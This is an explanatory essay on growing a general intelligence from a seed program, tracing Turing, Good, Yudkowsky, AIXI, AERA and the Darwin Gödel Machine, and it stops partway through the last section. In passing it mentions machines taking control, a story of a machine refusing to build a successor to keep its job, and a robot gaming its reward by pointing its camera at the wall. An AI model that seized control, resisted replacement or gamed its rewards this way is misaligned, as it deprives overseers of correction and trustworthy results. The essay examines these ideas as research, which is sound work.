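# Growing an open-ended intelligence from a seed program, and how much control its creator keeps

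## Why anyone would grow an intelligence instead of programming it

A seed program, or seed, is a small program that its creator hopes will grow into a general intelligence, a system able to do roughly the range of intellectual work that people do. It would grow by learning and by self-modification, which means changing its own code, parameters, memory or goals. The creator is the person or group that writes the seed and starts it. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a similar idea in 1950. The statistician I. J. Good extended it to machines that design better machines, and the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named it "seed AI" in the late 1990s. With a seed, the creator does not have to write the finished system, or even understand it. But the creator then has no design that shows what the finished system will do, so control is in question from the start.

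### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a person in typed conversation, a test he called the imitation game. He worried less about the memory it would need than about who would write the program. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end, and would have been surprised if the game took more than a billion (10⁹), about half the content of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that pace, sixty people working every day for fifty years would write about 1.1 billion digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50), if they discarded nothing.

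The estimate is crude because it assumes that somebody has to write every digit of storage by hand. But it led Turing to look for a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experiences, so one could write a program for a child's mind and educate that. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and that the mechanism might therefore be easy to program. Most of the time saved depends on this guess, which Turing put forward as a hope. He assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

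Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He thought it would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it, instead of waiting for a chance mutation.

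Part of the teaching would work by reward and punishment, which Turing defined without referring to feelings. A reward signal makes the events just before it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes them less likely. If a teacher can communicate only through these signals, the amount of information passed on can't exceed the number of signals given. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing the words, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The pupil would therefore also need a language in which it could take orders. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

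Turing's remarks on what the teacher would know have held up better than his arithmetic. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but can still predict to some extent what the pupil will do. Turing expected this to be most true late in the education of a machine grown from a well-tried design. The ignorance comes from the method rather than from carelessness, because the teacher supplies lessons and the machine turns them into whatever it then runs on.

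Elsewhere in the same paper, Turing described a small program he had set up on the computer at Manchester. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number. Turing used the example to discuss whether people could ever rule out that laws govern human behaviour, but it also bears on how well a teacher can predict a pupil without understanding how it works. A pupil selected for sensible answers should be easier to predict than that program, though even a long record of its behaviour does not guarantee how it will respond to an input nobody has tried.

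About a year after he proposed growing a machine intelligence, Turing (1951) raised the prospect that its creators would lose control of it. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme produced in Manchester, he said that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control.

### From the child machine to the seed AI

Turing had also asked whether a machine's thinking could feed on itself. He was answering an objection that goes back to Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century writing on Charles Babbage's planned computing engine, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds are subcritical, producing less than one idea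 for each they receive, and a few are supercritical. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, and acknowledged that the comparison was not an argument.

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, observed that once people have designed a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one. He called the resulting chain reaction an "explosion". He thought the outcome, whether a utopia or the extermination of the human race, would depend on how the machines handled the explosion, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

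Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) combined this idea with Turing's proposal to school a machine. He proposed training a machine much as one trains a baby, first by demonstration and reinforcement and later by talking to it. Its teachers would then explain to it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good disagreed with Turing's view of a child's mind as a blank notebook. He wrote that a baby is a very complicated device, the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, and one equal to a baby Newton only a small percentage more. He guessed, for what it was worth, that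 all this would happen by 1978.

The best-known version of this argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The definition by itself guarantees only the first of these steps. Each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, so Good's premises don't justify his claim that this would "unquestionably" happen.

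Good also thought that growing a machine, besides saving labour, could produce an ability that people did not know how to write down. He expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network. If its creators chose the parameters well, the network would largely take care of the meanings of words without anyone needing a detailed theory of meaning. Some knowledge of semantics would be useful to the instructor, but not necessarily more useful than it is to someone who teaches a child. Good had already accepted that the machine's reasoning would be obscure. In a note to the 1962 essay, he suggested that people would tend to credit a machine with a judgment when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

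Good wrote in his 1965 paper that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The creators would depend on the machine for the method of controlling it, which helps only if it is already willing to cooperate. Good also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He saw no great obstacle there, since the machine could acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself "out of all recognition". This avoids the refusal, but it relies on whatever the machine already wants and leaves the creator with a system that has changed beyond anything the creator built or chose.

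Yudkowsky, who later worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made self-modification central. Accounts that credit him with the term "seed AI" often cite his *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), but he was already using it in September 1998, when he gave his half-finished manuscript *Coding a Transhuman AI* the alternative title "The Art of Seed AIs" (Yudkowsky 1998). In a mailing-list post, *Re: AI*, he said that he had invented the term and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture (Yudkowsky 1999). It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build better hardware through nanotechnology. This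 is recursive self-improvement, self-modification that makes a system better at improving itself as well as at its tasks.

In Turing's plan, an experimenter inspects each child machine, finds its weakness and chooses the next design. A seed AI takes over that work, so its creator loses one of the main opportunities to step in. LessWrong, an online forum where many of Yudkowsky's readers write, defines a seed AI as one that rewrites its source code without human intervention, probably from a minimal starting intelligence, and whose success depends on "adequate starting conditions". Yudkowsky himself did not think the start would be slight. In *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80 percent of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10 percent into self-improvement and 10 percent into making the system "Friendly", his word for an AI that benefits people and does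 not harm them. If he was right, growing an intelligence saves much less work than Turing hoped, and the first practical problem is working out how much a seed must contain.

In the 1999 post, Yudkowsky was not worried that a seed AI might turn on humanity. By June 2001 he had written *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length work on how to make such a system benevolent. He thought the harm from failure could be arbitrarily large, and that it was safer to assume nobody could forcibly constrain the AI. On that assumption, the creator can influence the system only through what it is trying to do.

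### Agents, goals and rewards

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program that reads the board and picks a move. A goal is a state of the world that an agent's behaviour leads towards. Yudkowsky's example in *Creating Friendly AI* is a thermostat that turns on the heating at 72 degrees and the cooling at 74, and so steers the house towards 73. More elaborate agents predict the result of each possible action and use those predictions to choose, so their behaviour depends on their beliefs as well as their goals. An agent that wants a wet sponge will put it in water if it knows what water does, but Yudkowsky points out that an agent that wants a burnt sponge will do the same if it believes that water burns sponges. An observer who sees only the sponge go into the water cannot tell which goal the agent has.

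Yudkowsky also separates supergoals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from subgoals, which it pursues because they lead to something else. Someone who drives to work to earn money may take the train after losing the car keys, which changes the subgoal but not the supergoal. A growing system will change its subgoals all the time as it learns, and a creator has no reason to worry about that alone.

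A utility function puts a number on every outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weighs each number by its probability, so that the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome),

and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a delivery robot's function gives 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 4 to a late one and 0 to a broken one. A fast road with a 70 percent chance of arriving on time and a 30 percent chance of breakage scores 7, a slow road on which the parcel is sure to be late but whole scores 4, and the robot takes the fast road. If the creator had written −20 for a broken parcel, the fast road would score 1 and the robot would go slowly. One number in the specification, which is what the creator writes down in advance about what the system shall do or become, decides the behaviour.

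Good mentioned maximizing expected utility as a definition of rationality, adding that one must allow for the time and effort that thinking takes. A seed need not contain a utility function, but Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, whatever form those goals had at first.

Rewards are easy to confuse with goals. A reward is a signal that shapes a system's behaviour during learning, and a goal is what the system ends up acting to bring about. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera shows no dirt might learn to clean the floor or to point the camera at the wall. Both behaviours earn the same rewards, so the teacher cannot tell from the rewards alone which goal the robot has acquired.

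Learning within a fixed program is different from rewriting the program. Turing presented the problem as a paradox, asking how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules while the basic ones stay fixed, and he suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. A draughts program that adjusts the value it gives a king is learning within a fixed program, but it would be rewriting itself if it replaced the routine that makes those adjustments. A creator who can rely on the fixed part knows something about every later stage of the program. With recursive self-improvement, the creator may lose even that knowledge. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that most of the source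 code may be replaced from one generation to the next, making it unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to.

In Turing's proposal, the teacher could write the child machine, choose its lessons and discard it if it turned out badly. A seed AI takes over redesigning itself, and in time it may choose its own lessons and become too capable for its examiners to assess. The creator's role then ends early, much as genes wire up a brain but don't determine the memories it forms over a lifetime. This raises the question of what a creator who writes only the seed program still decides.

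## What a seed program must contain

A seed is the program and built-in knowledge that a system starts with. It doesn't include the computer that runs it, the lessons the system later receives or anything the system later writes into itself. A creator who writes only the seed still decides how the system will learn, what it will assume about the world and which goals, if any, it has at the start. Most people who hope to grow an intelligence want the seed to be minimal, but they use that word for three different properties: having short code, containing little knowledge, or needing little computation to become useful. A seed can have one of these properties and be very far from having the others.

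### Short code and long computations

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, described an ideal agent called AIXI that is minimal in both code and knowledge. It works in cycles, taking an action and then receiving an observation and a reward. It assumes only that a computer program could be generating what it receives. In each cycle it follows the plan *p* that maximizes

Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × V(*p*, *q*).

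The sum runs over every program *q* that would have produced the agent's observations so far. Here ℓ(*q*) is the length of that program in bits, and V(*p*, *q*) is the total reward the plan would earn from then on if *q* were the true environment. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the agent favours simple explanations without ruling out complicated ones. The formula is short, but no computer can evaluate it, because no general procedure can determine whether a program will eventually produce an output or run forever.

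Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In 2015 he and Jan Leike weakened that claim by showing that AIXI's optimality is subjective, because it depends on the language used to measure the length of programs. Even a seed that seems to know nothing therefore contains some assumptions about the world.

Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXI*tl*. Its creator sets the maximum program length *l* in bits, the maximum number of steps *t* that each program may take per cycle, and a maximum proof length. AIXI*tl* first goes through every proof up to that length and keeps the programs that provably never overstate the reward they can expect. In each cycle, it runs all these programs, and each one proposes an action and estimates the reward. AIXI*tl* then takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by these estimates,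 it does at least as well as any program within the limits.

Each cycle takes on the order of *t* · 2^*l* steps. If *l* is 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters of text or roughly one sentence, 2^*l* is about 10³⁰¹. A machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second for the age of the universe would complete about 4 × 10³⁵ steps. Even if every candidate program needed just one step, that would be enough for a single cycle with an *l* of about 118 bits, or fifteen characters. A computer a million times faster would raise that limit by only twenty bits. Searching for proofs takes longer still, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

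The code of AIXI*tl*, by contrast, hardly grows as its three limits are raised, because they are the only part of it that changes. Raising *l* from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about one bit to the code and multiplies the time per cycle by 10³⁰¹. We can therefore tell almost nothing from a seed's length about whether anyone has enough computing power to run it.

Hutter disagreed in theory with researchers who think intelligence must be complicated, but agreed that a usable system should start with special-purpose methods to reduce computation. His other reason for building in knowledge would apply even if computers were faster. A robot that knows nothing about itself may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, before it has had a chance to learn about batteries. Animals survive while they learn because they have reflexes, innate behaviour and, in some species, years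 of protected childhood.

### What a program can work out alone

The second sense of "minimal", little built-in knowledge, needs a measure of information. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* and stops. A million ones in a row have a low complexity because a short loop can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, since no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain, changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on *x*. They also give the rule that limits an isolated program:

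K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*f*) + *c*.

Here *f* is any deterministic computation and *c* is a constant. A seed with no input and no source of true randomness cannot output anything much more complex, in this sense, than itself. Only the stopping point adds complexity, because specifying the result after *n* steps requires specifying *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that the same logarithmic limit applies to successive versions of a self-improving program, so a billion rewrites would add about thirty bits.

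Some people argue that a closed system cannot improve itself. In the version Yampolskiy sets out, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the one it produces. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives a good reply. If a program simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner of the final round, the winner's Kolmogorov complexity cannot be much higher than the program's, however intricate the organism's biology. A few million random changes to the organism would raise its complexity sharply and probably kill it. Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of ability because it ignores running time and counts noise as information.

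Chess shows how much ability can come from computation alone. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave their program AlphaZero the rules of chess, a general search method and a neural network with random parameters. The program played against itself, and training adjusted the network to predict each game's result and the moves that the search preferred. With 5,000 specialised chips generating the games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72. Its training included no human games, but during training it came to play all twelve of the most popular human openings regularly.

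The trained network takes up megabytes, yet its Kolmogorov complexity is small, because anyone could reproduce it by rerunning the same short training program, with a short generator program supplying the random numbers. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov Complexity and Recursive Self Improvement* observed that the code for AlphaZero after one game and after 10²⁰ games differs only in the few characters that state the number of games. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count the time needed to play those games, which matters to anyone who needs a strong player soon.

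However long AlphaZero played, it could not find out who the world champion is or which opening its next opponent prefers, because the rules of chess are compatible with any answer. The same commenter's example was a hidden coin flip, whose result even a more intelligent successor could not deduce. Yudkowsky makes a related point on a larger scale. The laws of physics might take only 500 bits to write down, but picking out the Earth from everything those laws produce would take vastly more. A seed with enough computing power could work out mathematics without observing the world, but it would need observations to learn where it is.

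Chess is unusually well suited to isolated growth because its rules describe everything that can happen in the game. The resulting skill is also limited to chess. Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero's training method is general, but its creators had to supply the complete rules of each game, and nobody can supply complete rules for the situations a general intelligence would meet.

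Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what AlphaZero gained. They take an observer with a fixed limit *T* on computing time and find the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

which is the length of the program plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data X with its help. The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", the structure that this observer can learn. The remaining bits look random to it. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, epiplexity can rise a great deal when a short program runs for a long time.

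An experiment with cellular automata shows that programs of similar length that use the same computation can differ in how much learnable structure they produce. Cellular automata are rows of cells, each on or off, that change step by step according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. Finzi and colleagues ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the results. The models mastered rule 15 quickly and had little to learn from it. They made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving and acquired a lot of structure. A creator who compares seeds by length and computation could therefore miss the difference between one that grows and one that produces noise.

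Knowledge and computation can also partly replace each other. Stockfish relied on features that experts had written by hand, such as piece values and rules about king safety, and it examined 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined only 80,000, because its creators had instead used computation to train a network that focused the search on promising moves.

The channel through which a seed receives information about the world limits how fast it can learn. Hutter compared two ways of teaching AIXI a relation *R*, such as which objects have which properties. If the teacher only marks answers right or wrong, the agent gets at most one bit per cycle, so it needs at least K(*R*) cycles and usually far more. If the teacher shows correct examples, the agent needs far fewer cycles. This puts Turing's remark about the limits of reward and punishment in mathematical form.

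No one knows how small a seed for general intelligence could be. Mahoney, in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, suggested that its complexity must be at least that of the underlying hardware or programming language plus that of some model of the environment, which he could not estimate. Yampolskiy raises the possibility that a very small seed exists and that a search through all short programs would find it. Each bit added to the program length doubles the search time, so this would be practical only if the seed were extremely small.

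### The human genome as a seed

The human genome is the best-known seed that has produced a general intelligence. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, though *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) uses 3.2 billion. Each is one of four possible pairs and so takes 2 bits to record, which means 3.1 billion pairs take 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. That is about six times as long as the program of a billion digits that Turing thought might be enough for an adult mind. Sixty people working at Turing's pace would take about 280 years to write it.

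The human genome is far too short to list the connections of the brain it gives rise to. A common round estimate is that the brain has a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections. Naming one neuron out of a hundred billion takes about 37 bits, so listing where every connection leads would take around 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times the size of the genome. *Constructive connectomics* gives about 10 terabytes for a naive list of the connections in a mouse brain. It adds that such lists overstate how much information development needs, because they allow for a huge number of arrangements that no real brain would have.

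Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, contrasts this with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. The connections are largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. Naming a neuron takes 9 bits, so a list of the connections would take about 8 kilobytes, and the worm's genome can specify them one by one. A mammal's genome has to give rules for wiring instead. Zador thinks these rules still account for much of what animals can do, since many animals function well soon after birth, when they can have learned very little. If he is right, Good was closer to the truth than Turing, who hoped that a child's brain would be mostly blank sheets.

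*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a short set of rules can produce a large working artificial neural network. As *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the method, a small network acts as the genome and computes the connection strengths of a larger network, which performs the task. The small network cannot store each connection separately, so it can succeed only by capturing regularities. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applied the idea to networks with feedback connections. On both tasks it used, the generated networks performed as well as directly trained ones and were far more compressible. These results on small tasks support the principle but do not show how much a brain's wiring can be compressed.

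The figure of 775 megabytes is a rough guide to the size of a seed, and it could be too high or too low. The genome also describes the liver and the skin, and parts of it are repetitive, so the share that matters for intelligence must be smaller. On the other hand, a genome does nothing without a living cell to read it. The cell corresponds to the programming language in the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the language can add a constant to the length of the shortest program. Mathematicians can ignore this constant when they study ever longer strings, but it may be large compared with a single genome. A programmer starting with an ordinary computer would have to write some equivalent of what the cell contributes.

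The genome is also a compact seed, and Zador estimates that finding it took evolution hundreds of millions of years and countless quadrillions of individuals. Each child then needs years of experience. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* predicts that species with less genetic information relative to the complexity of their brains will depend more on learning after birth. A creator who writes a shorter seed program may therefore have to teach it for longer.

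### The parts of a seed

Knowing the size of a working seed does not tell a creator what to put in it. The most detailed early answer comes from Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He rejected the hope of finding a single principle behind intelligence, which he called "physics envy". In his view, a mind consists of many specialised parts that depend on each other, as a body depends on its heart. He arranged the parts in five levels:

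- code, which programmers write directly;
- sensory modalities, systems such as vision that find features in raw input and can also hold imagined scenes;
- concepts, the reusable categories that a mind forms from such experience;
- thoughts, which combine concepts into particular ideas;
- deliberation, in which a sequence of thoughts works towards the solution of a problem.

A seed needs all five levels from the start, though each can be crude. Yudkowsky imagined a "complete but imbecilic mind" whose small amount of intelligence could help to improve its parts. Evolution could not build such a system all at once, he argued. In his hypothetical example, an eye needs five genes, each occurring independently in 20 percent of a population, so only one individual in 3,125 has a complete eye. Evolution therefore has to add parts one at a time, and each has to be useful when it appears. A human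 designer can plan several parts together and install them at once.

To change itself, a seed also needs a working model of itself. It must notice when it uses a particular method, predict what the method will achieve, and use that prediction to decide where to direct its effort. It also needs a sense for code. Yudkowsky compared human programmers to blind painters, because humans did not evolve to perceive programs as they perceive a landscape. A system that could perceive code directly might program better than people while its general intelligence was still below theirs.

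Yudkowsky did not think self-improvement could substitute for these parts. He wrote that a seed AI does not avoid the problem of general intelligence "by bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". A system without much intelligence would remain at the level of an optimizing compiler, a tool that makes other programs run faster without changing their design.

Yudkowsky's evidence was mostly the human mind and the failure of simpler approaches up to 2002. Later results count against part of his list. AlphaZero, which used a general learning method, beat Stockfish at chess, although experts had built Stockfish's parts by hand. Large language models can write programs even though nobody designed a special sense for code for them. Training may create specialised parts inside a network, so Yudkowsky could still be right that a mind needs them, but a creator does not always have to write them. By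 2006, he had changed many of his opinions, though he still considered the paper a decent hypothesis about how human general intelligence evolved. His claim that self-improvement requires some intelligence to begin with has held up better. AIXI*tl* starts without it and needs an impractical amount of computation.

*Introducing Hyperseed-1* (Goertzel, 2024) describes a "fairly minimal" core ontology that might guide a system's reasoning. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher whose Hyperon project aims at general intelligence. An ontology is a set of basic categories and the relations between them, which a system can use to sort what it encounters. Hyperseed-1 is minimal in that it contains little knowledge. It is only one ingredient of a seed, because a separate program has to reason with the categories, and that program could still be long or need a lot of computation. AERA, a learning system,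 also starts from a small hand-written seed.

Yudkowsky objected to relying on such an ontology alone. He argued that a symbol labelled "hamburger" gives a program no knowledge of hamburgers unless something connects the symbol to perception and action. He thought a mind should form its own concepts from experience rather than permanently depend on programmers to supply them. A small ontology could still save a reasoning system much searching by suggesting which distinctions to try first. People could also read and check this part of the seed, although the system may later reinterpret the categories or stop using them.

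### A short script that calls a large model

The definition is hard to apply to systems that people are now building. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel reported that many people he met at a 2026 conference on artificial general intelligence were asking groups of AI agents to write a general intelligence from published papers. His own OmegaClaw is a loop of code that joins large language models to a knowledge graph, a store of facts linked by their relations. He proposes using such loops to start recursive self-improvement. A bare version could fit on a page. It would send the model the loop's own code, ask for an improvement, test the result and repeat. But the model has already learned from much of what people have written, so it is not obvious that the page of code is the seed.

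The script is arguably a very small seed in a very rich environment, if the model counts as part of that environment. A child has less than a gigabyte of genome and grows up among teachers and libraries, and nobody adds the libraries to the size of the genome. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion similarly argued that either his own code includes Wikipedia, along with anyone who might edit it just before he looks something up, or Kolmogorov complexity fails to capture what he can do.

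The argument for the opposite answer is that the script does nothing without the model, whereas a child without books still learns to walk and, among other people, to talk. By Yudkowsky's standard, all the intelligence the system starts with is in the model. Hutter considered a similar trick with AIXI, in which the creator leaves special-purpose methods out of the program and supplies them as its first input. He thought it would be cheating to say that such a system had no special-purpose methods, and concluded that the boundary between implementation and training is not sharp.

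The second answer fits the definition better, because knowledge that a system can use from the start is built in, whichever file contains it. The seed is then the script and the model together, and it is large. A model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, about 2,600 times as much as the human genome. A short program could regenerate AlphaZero's network from the rules of chess, but it could not regenerate this model, because training it again would require the text, which records many facts that no computation could deduce. The computation used for training also counts as part of what was needed to make this seed, even if someone other than the script's author provided it.

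Such a seed is minimal only in the effort it takes to write the script. Most of what the system believes or tends to do when it starts comes from a model that other people trained, so the person who writes the script is just one of the seed's creators. This matters for control, because that person can understand every line of the script and still not know what those beliefs and tendencies are.

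## How growth starts, and what keeps it going

Even a seed with the right parts needs something to prompt its first change, and each change must make further useful changes possible. In this kind of growth, called bootstrapping, a system uses what it has learned or built to learn or build the next thing. Many programs bootstrap for a while and then stop, so a creator needs to know what starts the process and what would keep it going.

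### Getting better at getting better

Training made AlphaZero better at a task, chess, but the method that adjusted its network did not change. A system gets better at learning when it needs fewer examples or attempts to master something new. Recursive self-improvement also requires the system to use its improved ability to improve that same ability again.

Running a program on itself is not enough to keep it improving. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimizing compiler run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent. After a few more there would be nothing left to gain, because the faster compiler can only make the same kinds of improvements as the original. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively.

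One way to check for recursion is to give a system an unfamiliar problem and a fixed number of attempts, record how much it improves, and repeat the test after it has modified itself. A higher score on the original problem isn't enough to show recursion, though many claims rest on little else. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) collected 114 studies in which an AI system's own output or experience helped change it and the researchers reported an improvement. In 90 of them, the researchers call their own loop or system recursive self-improvement. The audit criticizes researchers for evaluating what such systems produce rather than the recursion itself.

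### AERA, a system that learns from surprise

AERA stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes it along with a prototype, S1, which learned to conduct an interview by watching two people do it.

S1's seed had four commands: move a hand, grab, release and point. It had categories for what S1 could sense, such as an object's type and colour, a person's role, and speech. It also had simple models of what the commands do (grabbing an object links it to the hand, for instance) and a few top-level goals, including pleasing the interviewer. No sensor can detect whether an interviewer is pleased, so the creators counted that goal as met when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question.

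A model in AERA is a small program that links one pattern of events to another that should follow it. When the first pattern appears, the model predicts the second. If the second pattern is a goal, the model works backwards and makes the first a subgoal. By chaining models backwards in this way, S1 gets from a goal to a command it can carry out. Longer chains are less reliable, so AERA multiplies the reliabilities of their models. A chain of three models, each with a reliability of 0.9, scores only about 0.73.

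AERA builds new models after a surprise, which is either a failed prediction or a goal reached when no model had predicted it. Whenever AERA makes a prediction or adopts a goal, it starts a small program that stores relevant events until the deadline. If the outcome is a surprise, this program throws out the events that existing models have used and builds candidate models from the rest. It treats earlier events as causes of later ones. This is often wrong, but a bad guess does little harm because AERA tests every model against new events.

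The reliability of a model is

correct predictions / (all predictions + 1).

The added 1 keeps a new model's reliability score low. A model whose only prediction was right scores 0.5, and one that was right in all nine of its predictions scores 0.9. If a model's reliability falls below a set threshold, the rest of the system ignores its predictions, but the model keeps making them so its reliability can recover. AERA deletes the model if its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold.

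Nivel and colleagues illustrate how AERA generalises with a system whose goal is to find out which buses go to Reykjavik University. After two yellow buses on line 19 with different number plates get there, the system forms a condition that covers any yellow bus on line 19, whatever its plate, with a reliability of 2/3. When yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 fail to reach the university, it forms a rule against yellow buses in general and makes an exception for line 19. It keeps or discards these rules based on later observations.

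In the experiments, two people talked through avatars in a simulated videoconference. S1 received their tracked movements and the output of a speech recogniser, and afterwards took the place of one of them. In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the interviewee to pick up coloured cubes and spheres and put them elsewhere. After watching for about 2.5 minutes, or some 17 turns of conversation, S1 could play either role without errors. It had learned to move an object by grabbing it and then moving its hand, and to get an object moved by asking the other person. This is bootstrapping on a small scale, since S1 built the first skill from models of grabbing and hand movement already in its seed.

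The second experiment was an interview about recycling things like glass bottles and newspapers. It had a vocabulary of 100 words, and the creators gave S1 no grammar. S1 watched for about 20 hours and 8,000 turns, almost 500 times as much as before, and again made no errors afterwards. It also handled a new situation. While observing, S1 had seen the interviewer interrupt the interviewee when time was running out. When a human interviewee later gave unusually long answers early in the interview, S1 predicted that it would miss the deadline and interrupted.

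These results are impressive for such a small seed, but the test conditions favoured S1. The two people it observed were developers of the system, and one of them was its conversation partner in the second experiment. The team judged errors by inspecting videos of the sessions. A filter limited the speech recogniser to the 100 permitted words, and the conversation covered only a few objects and a narrow set of facts about them. The experiments can't show whether S1 learned interviewing in general or only how these two people interview each other.

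These results also provide little evidence about recursion. AERA records its own operations as if they were events in the world, so in principle one copy could learn to control another, for example by changing the thresholds for keeping models. The team had built this function but did not use it in the demonstration. The model-building procedure stayed fixed throughout, and the creators had barred the system from rewriting how it manages its motivations. Better models directed S1's attention towards useful events, which may have helped it learn later models, but nobody measured that effect.

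Nivel and colleagues also point out that AERA learns only when something happens that it did not predict. It has no curiosity and does not run experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge, and it has trouble with causes it can't observe. The team had tried "motor babbling", in which a system makes movements to find out what they do, but left it out of S1 because it worked only when the designers supplied suitable goals by hand at the right moments. A seed like this one therefore depends on its surroundings for growth, and stops growing once it predicts them well.

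### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine tries out changes to its own code without needing an unexpected event to prompt them, and records how well each new version performs. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the change will help, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test.

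The experiment started with a coding agent, a program that passes a software task to a language model and carries out the actions the model chooses. The agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Its language model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by the AI company Anthropic. The model's parameters stayed frozen throughout the experiment, but the system could rewrite the ordinary code around the model.

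In each round, the system chose a parent from an archive of agents. An agent was more likely to be chosen if it had high scores and less likely if it already had offspring, but every agent kept some chance. The parent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The new agent then took a coding test. If it ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive, even when it scored worse than its parent.

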